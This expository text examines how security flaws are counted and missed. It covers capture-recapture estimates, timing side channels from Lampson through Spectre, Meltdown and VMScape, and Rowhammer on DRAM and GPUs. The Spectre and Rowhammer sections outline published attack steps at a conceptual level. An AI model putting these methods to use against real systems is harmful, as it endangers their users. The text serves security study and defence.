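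The same team's results also show how much a score depends on the marking. Fifteen of the threats it reported, such as "the phone can be hacked", were too vague to assess. The 2019 version leaves these out and gives the team a precision of 1. The later version counts them as incorrect, which lowers the team's precision to 0.4 for the same list.

### Threats that the experts missed too

A deeper problem with recall than inconsistent marking is that a threat counts as missed only if it is on the experts' list. Suppose the list in Scandariato and colleagues' study contained half of the threats to the publishing system. A team that found 36 percent of the list, and nothing else, would have found 18 percent of the threats, but its measured recall would still be 0.36.

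In that study, a threat counted as correct only if it matched a leaf of a tree in the catalogue, which made the problem worse. A student who thought of a real attack that matched no leaf would have lowered the team's precision without raising its recall. The rule is reasonable for testing whether students can apply STRIDE, but such a test cannot show whether they have discovered a new class of attack.

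Studies of language models have the same limit if they use the same kind of scoring. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an experiment to test whether a model's advice helps people judge threats that someone else has listed. Participants see real and bogus threats to two common software tasks, and some can consult GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Mbaka and Tuma piloted the design with 41 students. The study can show whether people accept real threats and reject bogus ones, but it doesn't cover threats that nobody put on the list.

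Even whether a threat counts as bogus depends on assumptions. In one of the bogus threats, an attacker without an account submits code to a repository on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The experimenters explain that this attack fails if the repository's owner has set the rules GitHub provides to prevent it. An analyst who doubts that the owner has set them could reasonably disagree that the threat is bogus.

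Mbaka and Tuma note that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when the work is done. Practitioners therefore keep returning to their material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important. An estimate of how many threats remain to be found would help them, especially if it did not require a list of threats compiled by experts.

### Counting flaws that nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching another batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws if two teams search the same system separately.

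Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in the file-sharing service from the virtual-machine example, a second finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 24 are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 60. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 remain. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

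The estimate is rough because it depends so heavily on the overlap. With 15 flaws in common it would be 48, and with 9 it would be 80. It also makes four assumptions:

- The set of flaws stays the same while both teams search.
- One team's finds do not affect what the other finds.
- For at least one of the teams, every flaw is equally easy to find.
- The teams can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

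The third assumption is the least realistic. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team finds with probability 0.75, and 180 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.05. On average, each team finds 24 flaws, and about 11.7 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimate of about 49 flaws, when the system has 200. The estimate is too low because each team finds most of the easy flaws, which increases the overlap between the lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

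Teams that divide the work produce the opposite error. If one team examines the folder and the other examines the document viewer, they may have no finds in common, and the formula then gives no finite estimate.

Tuma and colleagues reported the counts needed to apply the formula to the two automotive firms. The last column shows the resulting estimates, which they did not calculate themselves.

| Threats | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | In common | Found in total | Estimate |
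|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, all | 12 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 26 |
| First firm, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Second firm, all | 40 | 32 | 14 | 58 | 91 |
| Second firm, high priority | 6 | 15 | 4 | 17 | 22.5 |

On these figures, each team found between a third and a half of the threats, which is close to the students' recall even though the calculation uses no expert list. But the two methods are designed to cover different parts of a system, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimated total. Easy threats have the opposite effect because both teams tend to find them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

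The second row of the table shows how misleading the result can be. At the first firm, the eSTRIDE team found every high-priority threat that the STRIDE team found, so the formula implies that none remain. That conclusion is based on four threats, which are too few to justify telling the truck drivers that the list is complete.

### The chance that the next find is new

A second method, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses repeated finds from a single search. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, the Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations.

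If any one observation in the record had come last, it would have been new only when no other observation was of the same kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next observation will be new.

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 random requests to the file-sharing service and records which path each one takes through the code. If 8 paths occurred exactly once, the chance that the next request takes a new path is about 8 / 10,000, or 0.08 percent. At that rate, someone who sends another 1,000 requests of the same kind has about a 55 percent chance of reaching at least one new path.

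Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a tester as a biologist sampling species. The species can be paths through the code or anything else that distinguishes one test from another. If every undiscovered flaw would appear as a new species, the chance that the next test finds a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a new flaw. A tester can therefore estimate a limit on the remaining risk before finding any flaws.

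The estimate is a probability, not a count of flaws. A chance of 0.08 percent could come from one path that a request takes with that probability, or from a thousand paths that are each a thousand times rarer. The estimate also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Many testing programs break this assumption by keeping the inputs that reached new code and varying them. An attacker who reads the source code and constructs a request to reach one particular line breaks it more seriously, because that request is not drawn at random from the tester's distribution.

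The Good-Turing method partly measures the chance of discovery on which Majumdar and Chavan's theorem depends. It can estimate the combined chance of everything the current search could still find, but it cannot divide that total among individual attacks. The total also excludes attacks that the search cannot find.

Capture-recapture has the same blind spot. Suppose the file-sharing service also has 500 timing leaks that neither team looks for. The teams still find 30 and 24 flaws, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 60, however many leaks there are.

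Tests can trigger a flaw without revealing it. If a service leaks a secret through its timing on every request, a tester who watches only for crashes can send ten million requests and record no sign of the flaw. To notice the leak, the tester would have to measure the timing, and would first need a reason to do so.

### How long flaws survive

Flaws that someone has found but not made public give some evidence of how many flaws analysts and bug hunters miss. In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 programs that exploit zero-day vulnerabilities. They found that an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average after the first discovery. Each year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile.

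Capture-recapture reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. If the stockpile were a fair sample of all flaws, public searchers would find 5.7 percent of the total in a year, so the total would be about 17 times the number they find in a year. But a group that collects exploits has good reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, so its stockpile is a biased sample. Public searchers may therefore find more than 5.7 percent of ordinary flaws each year. The figures also come from a period when people did most of the searching, so they are a poor guide to how long a flaw will survive now.

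If the rate of rediscovery is low, meaning that two searchers rarely find the same flaw, then fixing one more flaw usually leaves the attacker's own untouched. The defender's work becomes useful when it fixes a large share of the existing flaws, or changes the design so that attackers can no longer exploit a whole class of them.

### Whether cheaper search empties the pool

If software can search for flaws at a small fraction of what a human team costs, defenders can afford many more searches. How much those searches find depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose first that a system has 60 flaws that are equally hard to find, and that each round of searching finds 70 percent of those that remain. The first round finds 42, and after four rounds fewer than one is left on average.

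In the system with 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones, two teams find about 36 flaws, and the estimate of the total is about 49. Ten equally skilled teams find about 92 between them, nearly twice that estimate. The system had 200 flaws all along, but the first two teams missed most of the hard ones, so anyone who trusted the first estimate would wrongly think that new flaws had appeared. A hundred teams would be expected to find about 199 of the 200.

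A sudden rise in the number of finds is therefore consistent with both views. The proportion of repeated finds is more informative. In this example, the first team has already found about half of what the second team finds. Earlier teams have already found almost 80 percent of what an eleventh team finds, and about 97 percent of what a fifty-first finds. If independent searchers keep reporting flaws others have already reported, they are probably running out of flaws their methods can find.

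Real software also gains new flaws as programmers add code, and some repairs introduce flaws of their own. If a year's changes add more flaws than a year of searching and repair removes, easier searching can find many flaws without making the system safer overall. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair.

A new searcher can also examine things the old ones didn't. Running the same tool a hundred times as often makes it more likely to find rare flaws, but it still won't find flaws the tool can't detect. A searcher that examines something new, such as the combined effect of two harmless-looking flaws or the time a calculation takes, may find some of those. By then the old tools may be reporting almost nothing but repeats, which is reassuring mainly against attackers who use the same tools.

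## Timing leaks in software and processors

The time a calculation takes can reveal the data it works on, even if every result is correct. Researchers have described leaks of this kind since 1973. Yet in 2018, two new attacks called Spectre and Meltdown showed that nearly every fast processor then in use could leak secrets through timing, even though they computed exactly what their specifications required.

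### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates tax bills, on private data. He wanted to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner, and he called this the confinement problem. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it has to read the data it works on.

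Lampson began by listing possible leaks. The program could keep the data until the program's owner next called it, write the data to the owner's files, put them in a temporary file or send the owner a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill. He credited two further, less obvious leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

One leak uses the locks that stop two programs from reading and writing a file at the same time. The confined program opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, while the owner's program tries to open the same file and notes whether the attempt fails. Two more files keep the programs in step. In the other leak, the confined program alternates between calculating and using the disk, and the owner's program observes how fast the computer responds. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can transmit the message reliably however small the effect, as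 long as it is not zero, although this may take a long time.

He sorted the leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything that one program can write and another can read, and he counted the file locks among them. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer, are not meant for communication. The customer blocks a legitimate or covert channel by deciding what the program may put into it, and the operating system enforces the decision, slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses if necessary.

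Lampson wrote of leakage channels that "it is necessary to enumerate them all and then to block each one", but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a complete list because they illustrated every possibility he had been able to think of.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed likely to slow the system unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. One remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own work, but it was unclear whether this could succeed, since users also have clocks outside the computer. Course slides from Portland State University (2007) attribute the difficulty to shared resources,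 because the risk of covert channels grows as programs share a machine more efficiently. Timing was therefore a known leak by 1975, but designers had a performance reason to leave it open.

### A secret key in the running time

Lampson was concerned with programs that leak on purpose, but Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that a program can also leak a secret key by accident. In RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods, a computer raises a number *y*, which an eavesdropper can see, to a secret power *x* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*.

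A simple program does this by reading the binary digits of *x* from left to right, starting with a running result of 1. For each digit, it squares the running result, then multiplies by *y* only if the digit is 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so the running result goes through *y*, *y*³, *y*⁶ and *y*¹³, with three multiplications by *y*. The exponent 8 is 1000 in binary and needs only one such multiplication, so it takes less time.

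On its own, this difference reveals roughly how many of the digits are 1. Kocher's attack recovers the whole key, because the time for each multiplication also varies slightly with the numbers involved. Kocher acknowledged that people already knew about timing channels, but it seemed intuitive that accidental ones would reveal little more than a rough count of the 1s.

Attackers first measure how long the operation takes for many values of *y*. They guess the digits of the key one at a time. For each guess, they calculate how long the steps so far should have taken for each *y*, and subtract this from the measured total. If the guess is right, the remaining times vary less from one *y* to the next, because the subtraction has removed a real source of variation, whereas a wrong guess makes them vary more.

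With *j* timings and *r* steps still unknown, the chance that the right guess beats one with a single wrong step is about Φ(√(*j*/2*r*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 256-bit exponent on a 120-megahertz Pentium computer, the formula predicts 84 percent with 250 timings, and Kocher measured 88.5 percent. With 1,000 timings, it predicts about 98 percent. Attackers can recover from an occasional mistake because later guesses stop reducing the variation after a wrong digit, which shows them that they need to go back.

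One remedy is to make every operation take the same time, but Kocher warned that compilers, caches and instructions whose running time varies can reintroduce differences. Random delays only increase the number of timings an attacker needs. If 1,000 timings are enough when the running time varies by about 10 milliseconds, adding random delays that vary by about one second raises the number to ten million, which he did not consider an adequate margin. He preferred blinding, in which the program multiplies *y* by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards, so that attackers no longer know which numbers the program multiplied. He granted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

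### Work that the processor throws away

The cache, which let the guest in the shared-folder example spy on its host, stores data in blocks, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. If an attacker and a victim share some memory, the attacker can remove a block of it from the cache, let the victim run and then time a read of that block. A fast read means the victim has used the block.

When data are not in the cache, they may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. If the program's next step depends on those data, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened earlier and carries on, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise, it discards them and returns to a saved checkpoint.

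A wrong prediction therefore never changes what a program computes. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed for this reason that wrong predictions did not affect security. Kocher and colleagues used such predictions to read secrets on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM.

The basic example involves a bounds check, a test that stops a program from reading past the end of a list. The program has a list of 16 entries, numbered from 0, and receives a position *x* from outside. If *x* is less than 16, the program reads entry *x*, multiplies its value by 512 and reads a second, much larger table at that position. Otherwise it does nothing. The program also has a secret sentence elsewhere in its memory. The sentence begins with the letter T, which the computer stores as the number 84. The attacker can choose *x* and read the second table, but has no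 permitted way to read the secret.

1. **Training.** The attacker calls the program five times with a valid *x*. The check passes each time, so the branch predictor, the part of the processor that predicts the outcome of such tests, comes to predict that it will pass again.
2. **Clearing the cache.** The attacker removes the length of the list from the cache, along with the positions in the second table that will be timed later.
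3. **The speculative read.** The attacker calls the program with an *x* far beyond the end of the list, chosen so that "entry *x*" is the first letter of the secret. The processor has to fetch the length from main memory before it can finish the check. Meanwhile it predicts a pass and reads the value 84.
4. **The trace.** Still speculating, the processor multiplies 84 by 512 and reads position 43,008 of the second table, which copies that part of the table into the cache.
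5. **The rollback.** The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the 84 and everything it calculated from it, but the copy stays in the cache.
6. **The timing.** A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker times a read at each of the 256 positions 0, 512, 1,024 and so on. Only the read at 43,008 is fast, so the secret byte is 84.

Multiplying by 512 spreads the positions out so that each possible value falls in a different cache block. In practice the attacker repeats the procedure to average out noise, then moves on to the next byte. Kocher and colleagues' demonstration program, which they had not tried to make fast, read about 10 kilobytes per second on a tablet computer.

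A reviewer would find nothing to correct in this program, because the bounds check is in the right place and works. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of programs on web pages, that read private memory from the browser running it. The browser, Chrome, had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so they started a second thread that only counted down and used its count as a clock.

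A second form of Spectre uses the predictor that records where a program's jumps lead. An attacker trains the predictor so that the victim's next jump briefly goes to a gadget, a useful fragment of code that the attacker has chosen from the victim's own memory. The attacker can do this training from a different program, because the predictor that Kocher and colleagues tested did not track which program had made the earlier jumps.

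### How Meltdown differs

Spectre makes a victim's own code read data that the victim is entitled to read. *Meltdown* (2018) describes an attack in which the attacker's program reads forbidden data directly. The program requests an address that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To avoid waiting, vulnerable processors ran some of the following instructions with the forbidden value before refusing the request. Those instructions left a trace in the cache, which let an ordinary program read all of the computer's physical memory on Linux and OS X, and a large part of it on Windows.

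Kocher and colleagues attribute Meltdown to a flaw in how Intel processors, specifically, check whether a program may read an address. Meltdown is therefore easier to repair than Spectre, which needs only a processor that acts on predictions and leaves a trace of doing so. Operating systems blocked Meltdown by removing the kernel from the addresses that an ordinary program can request.

This repair is older than Meltdown. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that the repair's designers wanted to stop a different side channel, which revealed the kernel's location in memory when that location was meant to be unpredictable. The repair also stopped Meltdown, which they had not listed, because it put the kernel's memory out of reach whatever method an attacker used. It did not protect against Spectre, in which the victim's own code reads the memory.

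### A correct processor that leaks

Programmers rely on a processor's instruction set architecture, which specifies what each instruction does to the values a program can see. It generally doesn't specify how long an instruction takes or what it does to the cache, so a processor can meet its specification in full and still be vulnerable to Spectre. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* makes a similar point about the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold: a covert channel is typically a side effect of that base working properly.

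*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) puts this in mathematical form. Its authors worked at Google on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Their model has two levels. The upper level contains the states that a program can see, such as the values in memory. The lower level adds hidden state, such as the contents of the cache and the record of past branches, so many lower states correspond to each upper state. They call a processor correct if every run at the upper level has a matching run at the lower level, meaning one whose start and end states correspond to those of the upper run.

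Suppose a program receives one secret bit, reads address A if the bit is 0 and address B if it is 1, then erases everything it has read, including the bit. At the upper level, both runs end in the same state. At the lower level, the states differ because the cache holds A in one run and B in the other. The processor is still correct by the definition, and a later program could not recover the bit without a way to measure the hidden state. A program with a clock can do this by timing a read of each address, since the cached one is faster to read.

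A coarse clock makes timing attacks harder but does not prevent them. On a 3-gigahertz processor, a read from the fastest cache may be nine cycles, or 3 nanoseconds, faster than a read from the next level. The clocks that programming languages offer often have a resolution of only 1,000 nanoseconds. But if the program repeats the operation 334 times, the differences add up to 1,002 nanoseconds, which the clock can detect.

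Mcilroy and colleagues argue that repetition can expose nearly every optimisation in a processor. An optimisation is worth having only if it keeps saving time throughout a program's run, so an attacker can keep triggering it. This part of their argument is informal and assumes that the secret stays available while the attacker repeats the measurement. For example, Kocher's 1996 attack fails if the victim chooses a new secret exponent for every operation. But the argument is convincing for passwords and keys that stay in memory for a long time, as they often do.

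Kocher and colleagues therefore want instruction set specifications to define what a processor may leak. For example, one way to block Spectre is to insert an lfence instruction after a bounds check. This seemed to stop speculation in their tests on Intel processors, but Intel did not guarantee it in its documentation. After seeing a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers said they would add this guarantee to the definition of lfence.

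### Chrome gives up on the language

Many programming languages are designed to prevent code from reading memory outside the objects it has permission to use. Browsers relied partly on this protection to run code from different websites in a single process (one running program with its own memory). McIlroy and colleagues found that Spectre defeats it. They define a universal read gadget as a procedure that can return the data stored at any address in the process, even though the procedure is valid code in its language. They built several of these gadgets. One in C++ read more than 1,000 bytes per second with 99.99 percent accuracy, and a JavaScript version with a coarse clock read more than ten bytes per second.

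Before Spectre, a timing attack could reveal only data that a program was actually computing with, so programmers could protect a few sensitive routines, mostly cryptographic ones. A universal read gadget can also retrieve a password that is merely sitting in memory. Mcilroy and colleagues tried to protect all the code that V8 produces, and measured how much each defence slowed a standard set of JavaScript tests:

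| Defence | What it protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | Bounds checks and similar tests | 2.8 times slower |
| Replace jumps with a sequence that avoids the jump predictor | Jumps to attacker-chosen code | 1.52 times slower |
| Force an out-of-range position to zero | Bounds checks on arrays | 10 percent slower |
| Force every address to zero after a wrong prediction | Bounds checks and checks on the type of an object | 19 percent slower |

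Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that the last defence works in their model of branch prediction. If address zero contains no secret, a speculative run with this defence reads only locations that a correct run could also read. But the processor also makes predictions about memory, so it may read a location before an earlier instruction has finished writing to it and briefly use an old value. The proof does not model this behaviour, and they wrote that the resulting attack "defeats everything we could think of". Software defences can also be removed by accident. One engineer added an optimisation to V8's compiler that removed some of them because they have no effect in a correct run.

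Chrome's developers shipped some of these defences in 2018 and then changed their approach. They now put code from different sites in separate processes and assume that hostile code can read everything in its own process. They don't have to find every gadget in millions of lines of code, as long as one site's secrets are not in the same process as another site's code. This defence still relies on the processor to isolate processes from each other. That isolation also needed repairs, because Kocher and colleagues had already trained the jump predictor from a separate process.

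### Whether anyone saw it coming

Mcilroy and colleagues write that these design flaws were "overlooked by top minds for decades". That is fair for the complete attack, but others had already published most of its parts. Lampson described how information could leak through the speed of a shared computer, and in 1996 Kocher named cache hits as a likely source of leaks in several ciphers. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2003 cache attack on the DES cipher, a 2005 cache attack on its successor AES, and 2007 attacks that recovered keys through branch prediction.

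Some of the earlier work came very close. Their other references include a paper by Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and Gernot Heiser, first posted in 2016, whose title says that "your processor leaks information" and that nothing can be done about it. They also include a July 2017 report by Anders Fogh on a failed attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. Meltdown succeeded in doing this, and Fogh co-wrote the Meltdown paper.

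*The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995) gave a more general warning. It identified properties of a processor family that could have unexpected and undesirable results in secure systems. The paper observed that people examined hardware protection much less closely than software, and argued that this was becoming harder to justify as hardware grew more complex. The warning was correct, and a manufacturer that heeded it would have paid more people to look for leaks. But it was about where to look, and a designer could have agreed with all of it without suspecting that a discarded instruction might reveal a password.

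Designers foresaw ordinary timing channels and tolerated them, for the reason Lipner gave. They seem not to have foreseen the leaks from speculative execution. Mcilroy and colleagues say that everyone assumed wrong predictions were harmless because the processor undoes their results. There is little sign that anyone considered the attack and judged it too unlikely or too expensive to prevent. The rollback ensured that programs would compute the right answers, and people assumed it would also keep secret data from leaking.

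A careful analyst in 2016 could therefore have listed leaks through the cache and the branch predictor, and would probably have responded by protecting cryptographic code. Spectre combined these known leaks with the false assumption that discarded work leaves nothing behind. Had someone written that assumption down, others could have tested it. Testing might not have settled the matter at once, as Fogh's negative result shows. But by 2017 more than one team could find the attack, since Google's security group Project Zero found overlapping results independently of Kocher and colleagues.

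### Repairs and what got past them

Kocher and colleagues expected more attacks. They described variants that do not depend on a change to the cache, such as one that detects whether speculative work has kept the processor's multiplier busy. They concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculation could leak information, and they regarded changes to software and to the processor's built-in control code as stopgaps. In effect, they had defined the attack class in general terms, and researchers spent the following years finding instances of it.

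In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) leaked data that the kernel had just written by using the store buffer, a part of the processor that nobody had explored for this purpose. They also identified a cause of discarded work that earlier researchers had ignored. In conference slides, the Amsterdam research group VUSec (2022) listed several such attacks and, to model them all in a program that scans for gadgets, proposed searching for three general steps instead of known patterns: the attacker's data enter the code, the code reads a secret, and the secret leaks. Such a scanner can find combinations that nobody has published, although someone still has to specify what counts as a leak.

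Some repairs work only if every gadget has been removed. Earlier attackers had exploited the jump predictor by supplying their own gadgets through eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into the Linux kernel, so defenders restricted eBPF to privileged users. Wiebing, de Faveri Tron and colleagues (2024), in *InSpectre Gadget*, found usable gadgets in the kernel's existing code and leaked its memory at 3.5 kilobytes per second on what were then Intel's latest processors. They say that security on these processors depends on attackers having no gadget to exploit. Defenders would therefore need a complete list of gadgets, and the search of the kernel showed that they did not have one.

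In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack that crosses the boundary between guest and host, as in the shared-folder example. On many Linux servers, a host program called QEMU provides each virtual machine with its disks and other devices. In VMScape, the guest trains the processor's jump predictor and then causes QEMU to run. QEMU speculatively jumps to a gadget and leaks its own memory to the guest. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports that the researchers describe it as the first complete Spectre attack from a guest on its host that works in the default configuration without changes to the host's code.

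The attack leaked 32 bytes per second with 98.7 percent accuracy, according to SC Media, and succeeded in 43 percent of attempts. The rate is slow, but a guest that has found the address of a 256-bit encryption key can read all 32 bytes of it in about a second.

Processor makers had already introduced hardware features, eIBRS on Intel processors and AutoIBRS on AMD's, to stop less privileged code from steering the predictions of more privileged code. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* explains that these were not enough to stop the VMScape attack. An abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection* attributes this to incomplete isolation, with the hardware defences blocking the most obvious way for a guest to control predictions in the host but not every way. Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, who developed the attack, found that the predictor could not distinguish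 a host from a guest on any of AMD's Zen processors, up to the latest Zen 5. Recent Intel processors separate the two better but still have gaps.

The fix clears the predictor whenever control passes from the guest to QEMU, which typically slows the system by about 1 percent. The instruction for clearing it already existed as a defence against Spectre, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing defences are enough on its processors. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* points out that VMScape uses the same mechanism as the jump-predictor form of Spectre. Defenders had therefore known about this class of attack for more than seven years and had a way to block this instance with little slowdown, but they lacked a complete list of the boundaries where the defence had to apply.

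### How many such leaks remain

These cases show that serious omissions can last for years, even when many skilled people are looking for that kind of flaw. They do not show how many flaws remain, because they include only flaws that somebody found. Researchers also publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones, so Fogh's report is unusual, and nobody knows how many searches found nothing because there was nothing to find.

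Two teams discovered Spectre independently, and capture-recapture uses repeated finds like this to estimate the total number of flaws. The overlap suggests that by 2017 Spectre had become fairly easy to find, but one overlap is not enough to estimate the total. The later attacks also break the method's assumption that all searchers draw from the same set of flaws, because Minkin and colleagues examined a component that others had not, and Graf and colleagues examined a boundary that others had assumed was closed.

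A better estimate would have to start from the processor itself. Finding the side channels requires enumerating and modeling the relevant hidden state, a task that Mcilroy and colleagues name as the first of three open problems. Outsiders have to infer that state from measurements because manufacturers keep their designs secret. For example, Kocher and colleagues had to work out by experiment which parts of an address the jump predictor uses.

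A manufacturer's engineers could at least list every component that retains information after an instruction finishes, since they put those components there. Defenders could use the list to decide what to clear when control passes from one program to another, without having to foresee every way the next program might read the information. The list would omit leaks through power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which an attacker can measure while the instruction is running.

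## Memory errors, emissions and other physical effects

A computer holds its data as electric charge, draws a varying current, emits radio waves and makes faint sounds. Researchers have used these effects to change memory they had no permission to write, to read secret keys from across a room, and to send data out of computers with no network connection.

### A read that changes the row next door

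Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and to read any of them the chip has to open the whole row, which moves its charge into a buffer and then restores it. Charge also leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row at least every 64 milliseconds. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that opening one row repeatedly makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. This effect is called Rowhammer.

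Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive case, opening a row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so this takes about 7 milliseconds, well within the 64 milliseconds available.

An ordinary program with no special rights can flip bits in memory by reading it repeatedly. One test program read two addresses in different rows of the same bank (a group of rows that share a buffer), removed both from the cache, and repeated this millions of times. Over two runs on one 2-gigabyte module, it flipped nearly 23,000 bits with an Intel Haswell processor and 59 with an AMD one. A version that read only one address flipped nothing, because the row stayed open and the chip served every read from the buffer.

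The program never wrote to memory, but as Kim and colleagues point out, it broke two rules that software relies on: a read changes no data, and a write changes only the data at the address written to. In the access matrix, a guest with no right to write a file cannot alter it, but on these modules it could if the file was stored in a vulnerable row.

### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

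Kim and colleagues thought that with some engineering effort an attacker might use the effect to take over a computer, and left this for others to try. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did it the following year. Their attack uses page tables, which the operating system keeps in memory to record the physical pages (4-kilobyte blocks) each program may use. A program that could edit its own page table could give itself access to all of the computer's memory.

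1. The program allocates a large block of memory and hammers random pairs of rows until a bit flips. The same cells tend to flip again, so it can check in advance whether a particular flip would be useful.
2. It gives the page with the weak cell back to the operating system. Then it asks for the same file again and again at different addresses, so that the system fills most of the memory with page tables for it. Filling 3 gigabytes took about 3 seconds. One of these tables probably lands on the weak cell.
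3. It hammers the same rows again. The flip changes a page number in the table, so that one of the program's addresses now leads to a different physical page. Since most of the memory holds the program's own page tables, the new page is probably one of them.
4. It searches its addresses for one that no longer shows the file. Through that address it can edit a page table and reach any physical page.
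5. It overwrites the start of a program that runs with the administrator's rights, and runs it.

Seaborn and Dullien tested 29 laptops and found bit flips in 15. They warned that the sample was not representative and that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable. On one laptop, flips took less than five minutes to appear. After an update to its built-in software, the laptop seemed safe until some bits flipped after almost 40 minutes.

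They also escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that checks a program's instructions before running them. The check was reliable only if the instructions did not change afterwards, and a flipped bit could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one. The sandbox's developers responded by banning the instruction that removes data from the cache. Seaborn and Dullien noted that there might be other ways to hammer memory, perhaps even from a web page. Within months, *Rowhammer.js*, by Daniel Gruss, Clémentine Maurice and Stefan Mangard, showed how to do this in JavaScript without the banned instruction.

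Chip designers knew of Rowhammer as a defect, but hardly anyone had listed it as an attack. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that memory cells can disturb each other, and they tested for it in production. Intel filed patents on "row hammer" in 2012. Yet Seaborn and Dullien found almost no public discussion of the security implications, and suspected that vendors had seen only a reliability problem. The abstract of a 2015 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, suggests that people thought random errors would be impractical to exploit. However, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel had used random bit flips to escape from a Java virtual machine in 2003.

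### Better hammering, and graphics processors

Memory makers added a defence called target row refresh, in which the chip tracks the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a few rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to make it miss the ones used in the attack. Memory cells have also become easier to disturb as they have shrunk. Testers have flipped bits with about 10,000 openings on DDR4 memory, the generation after the DDR3 that Kim and colleagues tested, and with 4,800 on a low-power version. In *Phoenix* (2025), researchers from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits on all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested, which came from one manufacturer.

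Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, use a different kind of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. They found only eight flips in the four banks they hammered on an A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. But a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. The flip hit the top bit of the exponent in one of the numbers that make up a model. In the 16-bit format they used, this multiplies a small number by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

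Fourteen months later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same model of GPU, where GPUHammer had produced 16. The new attack relies on two findings about the hardware. The GPU merges repeated requests for a row if they come from the same group of threads, so the attack spreads them over several groups. The memory also applies its protective refresh only about once in 72 refresh intervals, rather than in every interval as earlier attackers had assumed. The attack can therefore hammer its real targets hard for five intervals and use the sixth for decoys alone.

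NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting codes as the main defence. These store extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. This worked against the earlier attacks because two flips almost never fell in the same block. Lin and colleagues tested four GPU models with the codes switched off and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere in the block, in which case the GPU "repairs" the wrong bit and reports no error.

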